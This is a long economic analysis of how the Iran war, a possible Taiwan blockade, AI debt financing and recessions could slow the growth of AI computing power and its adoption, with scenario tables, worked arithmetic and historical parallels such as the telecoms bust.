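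The Gulf may matter more to AI as a source of money than as a place to build data centres. Its AI investments reportedly total as much as $300 billion, and the sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars in AI each year, while total spending on AI infrastructure could soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf invested $50 billion a year and then halved that, the loss would equal 2.5 percent of $1 trillion. The cut would affect developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic far more than Microsoft or Google, which earn enough to pay for much of their own construction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East could easily supply $100 billion or more.

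Nobody has shown that this funding shrank. The UAE and Saudi Arabia said in March that they would not change their investment plans, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, but a fund can slow its payments without announcing it. If Gulf investment falls, Qatar's would probably fall first, because Qatar earns much of its income from gas and Ras Laffan will take years to repair. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send part of their oil through pipelines that avoid the strait, and oil shipments had largely recovered by October.

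### Oil prices, interest rates and building costs

Data centres use little oil, but higher oil prices can still raise their costs, as The Information, a technology news site, explained in March. Expensive oil raises the cost of transport and goods, which increases inflation. Central banks then keep interest rates higher than they otherwise would, so borrowing to build costs more. Before the war, investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cut rates during 2026. By late June, according to The Asia Group, they had begun to expect increases instead, and the yield on ten-year bonds was approaching 4.5 percent.

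Higher interest rates alone would not stop a profitable data centre. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, written off over five years at $8 billion a year. If the owner borrowed the whole sum, one extra percentage point of interest would cost $400 million in the first year and less as the debt fell, adding at most 5 percent to the yearly cost. The largest companies can afford this, but a small cloud company with a thin margin may not be able to. The Asia Group warns that even a modest rise in borrowing costs could make investors reconsider projects that have not broken ground.

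Lenders were still willing to lend at first. In the second week of the war, Amazon sold about $50 billion of bonds and had orders for more. Small investors were already pulling money out of private lending funds, but The Information attributes this mainly to doubts about the cost of AI and about loans to software companies. Larger government deficits also push up interest rates. It is therefore hard to say how much of the extra interest AI companies pay is due to the war.

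Building materials have become more expensive too. Aluminium costs 20 to 30 percent more than a year earlier, partly because the war cut Gulf supplies, and copper refiners pay more for sulphuric acid because much of the sulphur came through the strait. The Asia Group considers the combined effect of many such increases a bigger threat than the loss of any single input. This usefully corrects Epoch AI's argument, because construction firms and equipment makers do not earn TSMC's margins. But the Asia Group does not estimate the total. If metals made up 5 percent of a data centre's cost, a 30 percent rise in their price would add 1.5 percent to that cost.

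The Asia Group also cites an April Bloomberg report that roughly half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would open late or not at all, because transformers and switchgear take three to five years to arrive. Developers expecting equipment in 2026 must have ordered it between 2021 and 2023, so the war did not cause that wait. The war could delay equipment they order now, since South Korea supplies many of America's transformers and its factories are paying more for energy and metal. Any such delay would affect data centres due to open from about 2029.

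## A war or blockade over Taiwan

The Iran war cut off some of the helium that Taiwan's chip factories use, but the factories found other supplies. A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could stop the factories themselves. China claims the self-governing island as its territory. Bloomberg Economics judged in February 2026 that a war over Taiwan was probably not imminent but that the risk was rising. Neither a blockade nor an invasion has happened, so any estimate of the effect on AI depends on its assumptions.

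### What AI needs from Taiwan

A leading AI processor combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with short, dense wiring. Epoch AI describes CoWoS as a chokepoint for AI chips because conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections.

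Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking differ because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics estimates, using 2024 data, that Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of chips in the 3- to 5-nanometre generations, which current AI processors use. Most of that production is in Taiwan. TSMC also does almost all advanced packaging, according to a New York Times report relayed in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026).

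Packaging capacity would be harder to redirect to AI chips than logic capacity. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Phones, computers and other products used the rest. In an emergency, a factory outside Taiwan could switch from phone processors to AI processors, but AI chips already use nearly all of the packaging capacity.

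### What plants elsewhere could replace

| Place | Production in late 2026 | What is planned |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona (TSMC) | About 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nanometres | 3-nanometre chips from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona (packaging) | No CoWoS | Amkor, a packaging company, from early 2028; a TSMC plant under construction |
| Japan (TSMC) | Older generations | 3-nanometre chips from 2028 |
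| South Korea | Samsung's advanced logic chips; most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | Further expansion |

TSMC's Arizona plant would be less useful in a war than its capacity suggests. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that it handles 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan, according to a New York Times article summarised by 张. That is a small share of TSMC's output but a large share of what AI needs. If the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in 2025 and AI chips took 12 percent, as Epoch AI estimates, AI needed about 400,000. Arizona could make 360,000 a year if it made only AI chips.

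TSMC's Arizona plants could not replace its Taiwanese ones in a war. TSMC still flies every chip it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, so the finished dies would pile up in Phoenix. The Arizona plants also do not yet have the 3-nanometre process that Nvidia's newest AI processor, Rubin, needs. Taiwanese rules require TSMC to keep its overseas plants at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, according to 张.

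American packaging plants are at least a year away. Amkor aims to finish building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to SemiMedia, a trade news site. SemiMedia has published conflicting reports on whether TSMC's packaging plant in Arizona will open before or after Amkor's. It also reports that Microsoft, Qualcomm, Apple and Tesla are evaluating Intel's packaging methods as an alternative. Engineers would have to adapt and test a chip designed for CoWoS before Intel could package it.

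South Korea is the best-equipped substitute for Taiwan, but it is also one of the places a war would hit hardest. Samsung already makes advanced logic chips, but it would take months to rework a design made for TSMC's process so that Samsung could manufacture it. Korean memory makers would also have to ship their products through ports that Bloomberg Economics assumes the fighting would disrupt.

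Building more plants takes years. TSMC agreed to build in Arizona in May 2020 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in early 2025. Its plan for the site has since grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, according to TSMC, and President Trump broke ground on the fifth phase in Phoenix on 4 December (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). Even after its machines are installed, a plant can need up to a year to test its production lines and raise output (TrendForce, 2025). The most advanced chips may take longer because making them involves more than 1,000 steps.

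*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the US is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. This could give China a reason to act sooner, while cutting off Taiwan would still hurt American AI, though the paper expects politics to matter more to Chinese leaders than AI. Cutting off Taiwan would also hurt China, which receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

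### Two estimates of the economic cost

| Fall in first-year GDP | War (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade (Vision of Humanity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | not given |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 7% |
| South Korea | 23% | not given | not given |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% | nearly 40% |

Bloomberg Economics adds up losses from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, it assumes that the world loses all of Taiwan's production and that, in a war, China also stops exporting its own chips. It then assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in line with the supply, as when a car factory stops because it lacks one part. In the war scenario, production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and by 65 percent for other chip-using industries, such as cars.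 Bloomberg estimates the knock-on losses, for example at steelworks that supply car makers, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

The model assumes that a war would end all trade between the US and China and that American allies would put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. Where an industry suffers from both a chip shortage and lost trade, the model counts only the larger loss. It also assumes that market volatility would jump about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

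Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of the world's output, so even a 75 percent fall in all of them would cut world output by about 4 percent. More than half of the 9.6 percent loss must therefore come from knock-on effects, trade and markets.

Both scenarios last a year, which is probably too long. The report describes a war of a few months as plausible, predicts that somebody would break or lift a blockade well before a year had passed, and notes that stockpiles could soften the shortage. Other omissions make the estimate too low. The model excludes nuclear weapons, attacks on the American or Chinese mainland, and a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals. It also doesn't fully capture a crash in AI shares, although investors have bet heavily on companies that depend on TSMC. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15 percent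 of GDP.

Vision of Humanity estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion and a full conflict $10 trillion, but it publishes no method alongside these figures. Readers therefore can't tell why its estimate of a blockade's cost is about half of Bloomberg's for the world and about three times Bloomberg's for Taiwan. Its total for a full war is close to Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion, but without a second published method that agreement is weak confirmation.

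Both estimates are of GDP, to which AI still contributes little, so they don't measure the effect on AI. That effect depends on the number of chips in data centres.

### How far a war would set back computing power

Existing chips would keep running. An insurer whose AI claims tool runs in a Texas data centre could still use it the day after an invasion, because the data centre would need electricity but not new processors. The war would reduce growth in computing capacity.

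If an installed stock of 100 chips doubles every year, it reaches 200 after one year and 400 after two, so chipmakers add 100 chips in the first year and 200 in the second. If a war cuts the supply of new chips by 70 percent for those two years, they add only 30 and 60, and the stock reaches 190. Without the war, it would have reached 190 after about 0.9 years, so the war delays growth by about 1.1 years.

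More generally, if the stock grows *g*-fold a year and the war removes a share *f* of new chips for *T* years, the stock grows by a factor of

*S* = 1 + (1 − *f*)(*g*ᵀ − 1),

and the setback in years is *T* − ln *S* / ln *g*.

The real stock has been growing faster than in this example. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too. Most rows of the table use 2.5-fold annual growth, and every row starts from 100.

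| Assumptions | Stock without war | Stock with war | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly; 70% of new chips lost for 2 years | 400 | 190 | 1.1 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold; 70% lost for 2 years | 625 | 258 | 1.0 years |
| The same, and 10% of chips wear out each year | 625 | 244 | 1.0 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold; all new chips lost for 2 years | 625 | 100 | 2.0 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold; 70% lost for 4 years | 3,906 | 1,242 | 1.3 years |
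| Grows 2.5-fold; surviving plants make 45 a year for 4 years | 3,906 | 280 | 2.9 years |
| The same, with 10% wear-out | 3,906 | 220 | 3.1 years |

If computing power is growing faster, the war destroys more of it but causes a slightly shorter setback, because a fast-growing industry makes up a given shortfall sooner. If the whole stock grew threefold a year, as Epoch AI reports it did in 2025, the setback in the two-year case would be 0.9 years.

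The 70 percent is an assumption, close to the 75 percent fall in advanced electronics in Bloomberg's war scenario. It is probably too low for the first months, since almost nobody outside Taiwan can do the packaging. Huawei would keep making AI chips in China, but by Epoch AI's estimates its output in the third quarter of 2025 had only a tenth of the computing power of Nvidia's output of a single model, the B300.

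If the surviving plants kept expanding at the old rate, production would follow its old path about 1.3 years late, however long the outage lasted. But factories in Arizona and Korea could hardly increase output 2.5-fold a year while a war disrupted their suppliers. If they only kept up their initial output, 45 units a year in the example, a four-year outage would set computing power back by almost three years.

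Chip wear-out barely matters in a short war and adds a few months to the delay in a long one. Epoch AI ignores it because the stock of chips normally grows much faster than chips fail, but that is no longer true when few new chips arrive. The 10 percent figure is illustrative. Owners might well run old chips for longer than usual, since they normally scrap many of them only because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

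What happens after the war may matter as much as the outage. In the doubling example, if Taiwan's factories survived and output immediately returned to what it would have been without the war, they would add 400 in the third year. The stock would reach 590 instead of 800, and the setback would shrink to about five months. That is roughly the hopeful case for a blockade, though Bloomberg's researchers think idled factories could need months to resume exports. If missiles had destroyed the factories, or their engineers had fled, the setback would keep growing after the fighting stopped.

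The shortage would hit some users of AI harder than others. The leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If they used a third of it, they could in principle triple their supply without any new chips by outbidding everyone else. The best models might then keep improving for a year or more while the insurer paid much more for its claims tool, or waited for capacity. This assumes that the laboratories could still raise money during a market crash. The calculation also leaves out better software, which would let the same chips do more work.

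### War as an accelerator

War can also speed up a technology. Governments at war pay for factories that private investors would not finance, and buy the output before a market develops. In the US, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of others, so the government could direct the Arizona plant to make AI processors instead of iPhone chips. The Institute for Economics and Peace argues on Vision of Humanity that the destruction of Taiwan's factories could push the US, the EU, South Korea and Japan to speed up chip projects that bureaucracy and a lack of capacity now hold back.

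Rubber in the Second World War is a close parallel. In early 1942 Japan conquered the parts of South-East Asia that had supplied about 90 percent of America's natural rubber. The US government paid for dozens of synthetic rubber plants and got rival companies to share their patents. American output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from almost nothing in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1945. Meanwhile the government rationed tyres and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to make them last.

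The rubber programme is an encouraging precedent, but chips would be harder to replace. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the US had the raw materials and a stockpile of about a million tons, more than a year's supply. By contrast, Bloomberg's researchers expect chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade. Engineers in Taiwan hold much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips with few defects, and the machines come from several countries. The US would start further ahead than in 1942 in one respect, because a large plant in Arizona already makes AI processors, though it cannot package them.

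The war in Ukraine has sped up the use of AI. In 2023 the Ukrainian government set up Brave1, an organisation that funds and tests new military technology, and let drone makers earn profits of up to 25 percent on state orders. Production rose from a few thousand drones in 2022 to about two million in 2024, according to officials. When Russian jamming began to cut the radio link between pilot and drone, Ukrainian firms added AI that keeps the drone on its target without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

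Ukraine could do this because the drones use small, cheap chips and it could still import parts, many of them from China. A war over Taiwan would cut off most of those supplies for the US and its allies. Faster military use is also weak evidence that insurers and hospitals would adopt AI faster, since they might have to wait while the armed forces took the scarce chips. Ukraine's economy shrank by more than a quarter in 2022, the first year of the full-scale invasion.

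## The debt behind the AI boom, and what a crash would stop

A war over Taiwan would stop factories from making chips. In a financial crash the factories could keep running, but many of their customers would be unable to pay. Until 2025 AI companies could pay for most of their construction from their own earnings. They now borrow so much that a loss of investor confidence could halt data centre projects that already have chips, power and permits.

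### Where the money comes from

Financiers use the term "hyperscalers" for the owners of the largest data centres, usually meaning Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants, has repeatedly exceeded forecasts. As of October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, analysts on average expect the five hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2028. In December 2025 they had expected less than $600 billion.

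Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus its capital spending. The hyperscalers' free cash flow has been falling, and by October Alphabet's and Meta's had turned negative. They therefore need outside money to keep building at this pace, and it comes from several kinds of investor.

| Source | How it works | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | Cautious investors lend to companies with strong credit ratings | Hyperscalers: over $305 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total |
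| High-yield bonds | Investors lend to weaker companies at higher interest | AI companies: 41 percent of new US issues by mid-2026, leaving out refinancing |
| New shares | Investors buy part of the company | Alphabet: nearly $85 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Private credit | Investment funds lend directly, outside public markets | Growing fast from a small base |
| Leases and guarantees | Another company borrows, relying on a hyperscaler's promise to pay | Together with the hyperscalers' own debt, over $4 trillion |

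The bond total is a Bank of England estimate for the whole year, equal to about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the hyperscalers' share at 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. The two institutions probably define the market or the period differently. The hyperscalers started borrowing heavily only recently, so they owed just 3 percent of outstanding US dollar investment-grade debt at the end of 2025.

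Leases are the hardest part of the debt to see from outside. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. A company set up for the project borrows $8 billion and raises the other $2 billion from investors. A hyperscaler leases the building, and the project company uses the rent to repay its lenders. The $8 billion does not appear among the hyperscaler's own borrowings. If the lease runs for fifteen years, the lenders are fairly safe. If the hyperscaler can leave after five, repayment depends on finding another tenant, unless the hyperscaler has also guaranteed the building's value.

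Lenders and the hyperscaler's shareholders both need to know these terms, but companies often keep them private. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

### Companies that finance their own customers

Hyperscalers and chipmakers also invest in AI developers, which then buy computing services or chips from them. For its Global Financial Stability Report of October 2026, the IMF reviewed 14 such deals that companies had disclosed since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an IMF article introducing the report, puts the totals at about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* points out that these figures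 should not be added together, because they measure ownership, borrowing and promised purchases. The developers that received the investments owe about $320 billion of the debt, including loans guaranteed by their investors.

Such deals can give the developer computing power it could not otherwise afford and give the investor a customer. The IMF worries about what it calls "wrong-way risk", meaning that the investment loses its value just when the customer stops buying.

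Suppose a cloud company buys a $10 billion stake in an AI developer and guarantees $5 billion of its loans. In return, the developer promises to buy $30 billion of cloud services, on which the cloud company expects to make 30 cents of profit per dollar. After buying $5 billion of those services, the developer goes bankrupt. The cloud company loses its stake, has to repay the $5 billion of loans, and misses out on $7.5 billion of profit from the remaining $25 billion of services. The total is $22.5 billion if it recovers nothing.

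If the cloud company had instead spread the stake, the guarantee and the contract over three unrelated firms, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, its average loss would be the same. But its chance of losing all three would fall from one in ten to one in a thousand. The $1.4 trillion carries a similar risk on a larger scale, because a handful of developers account for most of the financing and the promised purchases.

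Circular deals also make it hard to tell how much customers want AI, as the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns. If a developer buys chips with the chipmaker's own money, the chipmaker records the sale as revenue even if the developer has few paying customers.

The IMF has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, said companies were funding the boom mainly with equity, so a fall in prices need not spread to the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) still thought the effect of circular deals on financial stability was modest. By October it ranked a fall in AI-related asset prices among its three main risks, alongside government bond yields and cyberattacks.

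### The July fall and two scenarios

In July 2026 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 20.6 percent, according to Endowus' *AI rally holds, but breadth narrows* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, ended the month unchanged. Fortune (2026) reports that Micron lost 29 percent and Intel 35 percent, while Nvidia rose. TSMC's American shares lost 15 percent in the month that the company raised its forecasts for revenue and spending. Chip shares had nearly doubled between January and late June, so even after the fall the index was more than 50 percent above its level at the start of the year.

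Borrowing made the fall steeper. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $25 of her own money and $75 from a bank loses 80 percent of her money if the shares fall by 20 percent. The bank then asks for more cash, and if she has none, it sells her shares, which pushes the price down further. The IMF gives the example of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had made large bets on AI with borrowed money and had to sell in July after its lenders demanded more collateral.

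The Bank of England concluded in its September record that such forced selling had amplified the July fall but that the trouble had not reached core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Analysts at the investment data firm MSCI similarly argue in *Markets in Focus* that investors were unwinding crowded positions and had not changed their minds about the companies. Shares fell again in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week and then recovered part of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (in Chinese).

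Bank of England staff had already estimated, for the July report, how a much larger fall would affect Britain. They assumed that US shares would fall by 45 percent over six quarters because investors had lowered their expectations of AI's profits and productivity. They also assumed a lasting fall in the dollar and a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the extra interest companies pay compared with governments. In this scenario UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, with 1.1 points coming from higher borrowing costs for companies and 0.8 from the fall in shares. The staff judged that UK banks could withstand it because the banks had passed stress tests with worse assumptions.

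Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* describes a milder scenario from the IMF. In it, AI needs less investment and earns less than investors hoped, and by 2028 world GDP is 0.4 percent lower, investment 1.3 percent lower and consumption 0.6 percent lower. The IMF adds that heavy borrowing could make the shock worse. Even so, 0.4 percent is much less than the 5.3 percent that Bloomberg Economics estimates for a blockade of Taiwan.

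Both scenarios show what would follow a crash, not how likely one is. The IMF's actual forecast is that the world economy will grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). AI investment has helped growth hold up during the Iran war, so a crash would remove that support while energy was still expensive.

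### How much the profits reassure

Many investors answer these warnings by pointing to profits. The main AI companies have been profitable, and the IMF says this reduces the pressure on their share prices (Bentzien, 2026, *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*). Vamvakidis and Wu describe the companies' earnings growth as exceptional, and good results early in 2026 led analysts to raise their forecasts again. Most hyperscalers have low debt and credit ratings of AA- or better, and by July investors had bought their bonds without demanding noticeably higher interest. The IMF's stress test suggests that the world's banks would get through an AI crash combined with an energy shock, although banks holding 22 percent of global assets would fall below regulatory capital limits.

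These are good reasons to think that Microsoft or Alphabet would survive a crash. They are weaker evidence that the current pace of building will continue, because today's profits reflect only part of the cost of today's building. Suppose a company's business brings in $80 billion a year and it spends $100 billion a year on data centres, writing off each year's spending evenly over five years. In the first year only $20 billion counts as a cost, so the company reports a profit of $60 billion, although it has paid out $20 billion more than it took in. By the fifth year the yearly charge reaches $100 billion, and if the business has not grown, the company reports a loss of $20 billion.

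The profits of chipmakers and equipment suppliers also depend largely on the five hyperscalers, so if two or three of those companies spent less, earnings would quickly fall throughout the supply chain.

The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the IMF sees growing evidence for two possible triggers. AI may bring smaller economic gains than investors expect, or it may need less investment. Both are equally bad for lenders, but they affect users very differently. If the gains are disappointing, the insurer from the first section has less reason to buy its claims tool. If developers learn to run good models on far fewer chips, many data centres lose their tenants, but the insurer can buy the same tool for less.

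### What would stop, and what would keep running

| Would stop or shrink | Would carry on |
|---|---|
| Data centres that have no financing yet | Data centres in operation, and most that are nearly finished |
| Orders for new chips | Chips already installed |
| Developers and small cloud companies that need new money every year | Released models, especially those that anyone can download |
| Training of much larger models | AI tools that firms already use and pay for |

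Data centres would keep opening for a year or more after a crash, because many of those under construction would still be worth finishing. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and a crash cuts its value on completion to $5 billion. An owner who has already spent $6 billion would do better to finish it, since the remaining work costs only $4 billion. If the owner has spent only $1 billion, finishing costs another $9 billion and is not worthwhile. Openings would fall later, when projects that nobody had started before the crash would otherwise have been completed.

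The smaller companies would run out of money first. Neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers. Some private credit funds have already become more selective about data centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Trouble at one borrower can also make lenders refuse similar ones.

Hyperscalers could still spend what their own businesses bring in. In 2025, when their investment first outgrew that income, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion. If a crash forced them back to that level, they would cut their planned 2026 spending by about 45 percent. This estimate is rough, since a recession would also reduce their income from advertising and cloud services.

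A developer that spends more than it earns would have to raise prices, cut its research, sell itself to a richer company or go bankrupt. Its finished models would still exist, and a buyer would have good reason to keep running any that earned more than they cost to operate. The insurer might have to pay more or switch suppliers quickly. Both risks would be greater if the developer had been charging less than cost and relying on investors to cover the difference.

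### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. Their capital spending fell from roughly $120 billion in 2000 to $110 billion in 2001, $70 billion in 2002 and less than $60 billion in 2003. Global Crossing, which had laid cables across the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July, with about $41 billion of debt, was then the largest in American history. The same month Michael Powell, who chaired the federal telecoms regulator, told the Senate that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

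The industry also had circular deals. Lucent, which made network equipment, promised up to $2 billion of credit to Winstar, a young telecoms company that was buying its equipment. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost both a borrower and a customer.

The companies left behind a large surplus of fibre. By one widely quoted estimate from 2002, less than 3 percent of what had been installed was in use. Bankruptcy let buyers acquire these networks cheaply. In 2003 the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. Owners who had paid so little could charge low prices and still make money, and by 2004 long-distance capacity cost around 90 percent less than before the crash. Google began buying unused fibre around 2005, the year YouTube opened, and Netflix started streaming films in 2007.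 Cheap long-distance capacity made it affordable to send video to millions of people, though they also needed fast connections at home.

Households kept adopting broadband throughout the bust. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, about 3 percent of American adults had it at home in 2000 and about 16 percent in 2003. Investors had stopped paying for new long-distance cable, but the country already had more than it needed, so the loss of investment did not slow adoption.

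AI companies, by contrast, are already using nearly all their chips, so a similar fall in spending would slow the growth of available computing power. If companies have 100 chips and their stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate used above for the Taiwan scenarios, they had 40 a year ago and have added 60 since. If their yearly purchases then fell as telecoms spending did, to 92, 58 and 48 percent of those 60 chips, they would add about 119 over three years, bringing the stock to 219. Without the crash, the stock would have reached 219 in about ten months instead of three years, so the crash would set computing power back by a little over two years. If each dollar bought 40 percent more computing power every year, the setback would be about 1.7 years.

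This estimate is pessimistic, because the hyperscalers are far richer than Global Crossing was, and 2.5-fold growth might have slowed anyway as chip factories and power grids reached their limits. Still, the estimate suggests that a deep financial crash could delay the growth of computing power about as much as losing most of Taiwan's chips for two years.

### Why leftover chips would lose value faster than fibre

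Glass fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can multiply the capacity of an old cable by replacing the equipment at its ends. A chip can get faster only through better software. If performance per dollar improves by 40 percent a year, a new chip would do nearly four times as much work per dollar as one that had sat unused for four years. Google could wait until 2005 to buy cable from the 1990s, but a company that waited that long for leftover AI chips would get very little for its money.

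Leftover chips would be useful straight away, however. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an Nvidia H100 earns more than fifteen times as much in rent as its electricity costs. Even if the rent fell by 90 percent, a new owner who bought the chip cheaply would still cover the electricity, though staff, cooling and repairs would take some of the rest. Computing power could therefore become much cheaper within months of a crash, and stay cheap until the chips wore out or the surplus disappeared.

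How long chips stay useful is uncertain. The Bank of England notes that present shortages keep old chips in demand, while rapid improvement shortens their lives. Chip lifespan matters to lenders too. If chips last five years and the loan matches their life, a company that borrows $10 billion to buy them has to repay $2 billion a year, plus interest. With a ten-year loan, it would repay only $1 billion a year, plus interest. Bond investors generally prefer longer loans, and so far most of the long-term debt has paid for buildings. That is changing, and JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years.

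The buildings and their power supply are more like fibre. A site with a grid connection would keep its value for anyone who would otherwise wait several years for one, and the next owner could fill it with newer chips. Some buildings would still need expensive changes, because each generation of AI chips has new power and cooling requirements.

Cheap computing power would help only customers who were ready to use it. An insurer that had already connected its records and retrained its staff could expand its claims tool at once. If an insurer needed two more years to prepare, most of the cheap chips might be out of date by the time it was ready. The crash would also make credit more expensive for that insurer and its customers while it was deciding whether to pay for the preparation.

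## Recessions and weak economies: what 2008 and 2020 did to technology adoption

A recession also affects the firms that would use AI, such as an insurer planning to rebuild its claims department. Some research finds that firms adopt new technology more slowly in a recession, and some finds that recessions push them to adopt it.

### Why a slump can work both ways

Companies have to pay for new technology before it earns them any money. In a recession, an insurer has less cash, its bank may refuse a loan, and its managers are busy keeping the company in business. Faster claims processing is also worth less when there are fewer claims to settle.

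Reorganising is cheaper when staff are idle. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims staff and each needs a month of training on a new system. In a busy year, the insurer has to cover those 100 months of work with overtime or temporary staff. If a recession cuts claims by a tenth, ten people have nothing to do, so the insurer can train ten at a time and finish in ten months without delaying claims. Falling income also gives it a stronger reason to save labour.

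An insurer with ten idle employees in a recession can use their spare time to adopt new technology only if it can afford to keep them. A recession can therefore speed up adoption at a firm with savings and stop it at a rival without them.

### Slower adoption after 2008

*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence that recessions slow adoption. It tracks how 26 production technologies, from tunnel kilns to CT scanners, spread through British and American firms between 1947 and 2003. For each technology, the paper divides the number of firms that had it by the number that did not, and measures how fast this ratio grew. Because technologies usually spread fastest when they are new, the paper adjusts for each technology's age before comparing this growth with the state of the economy.

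When GDP per person was 1 percent below trend, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grew about 3.7 percentage points less that year. Suppose 20 percent of insurers have an AI claims tool and the ratio normally grows by 40 percent a year. After three normal years, 41 percent would have the tool. If GDP per person stayed 4 percent below trend for those three years, the ratio would grow by only 25 percent a year and the share would reach 33 percent, which would normally take two years. The slump would therefore delay adoption by about a year, though given the statistical uncertainty in the estimate, the delay could be anywhere from five to 19 months.

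The 26 technologies predate the 2008 crisis, for which there is less data. Anzoategui and colleagues studied the spread of broadband access, online buying and online selling among British firms. The average speed at which these spread fell by 75 percent in the 2008–2009 downturn, then recovered to about 10 percent below its average.

They also built a model of the US economy to estimate how slower adoption affected productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment. Between 2005 and 2015, productivity fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its earlier trend. They estimated that about 6 of those points came from firms creating and adopting fewer new technologies. They attributed most of the decline before the recession to less productive research, and most of it afterwards to slower adoption.

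The economist John Fernald and his colleagues attribute the slowdown to bad luck instead. It began around 2004, so the crisis cannot have started it. The model can account for the early start, but how much of the slowdown it attributes to each cause depends on its assumptions. It does not seem to exaggerate how sensitive adoption is to the economy, though, because adoption in the model responds only about half as strongly as it did for the 26 technologies.

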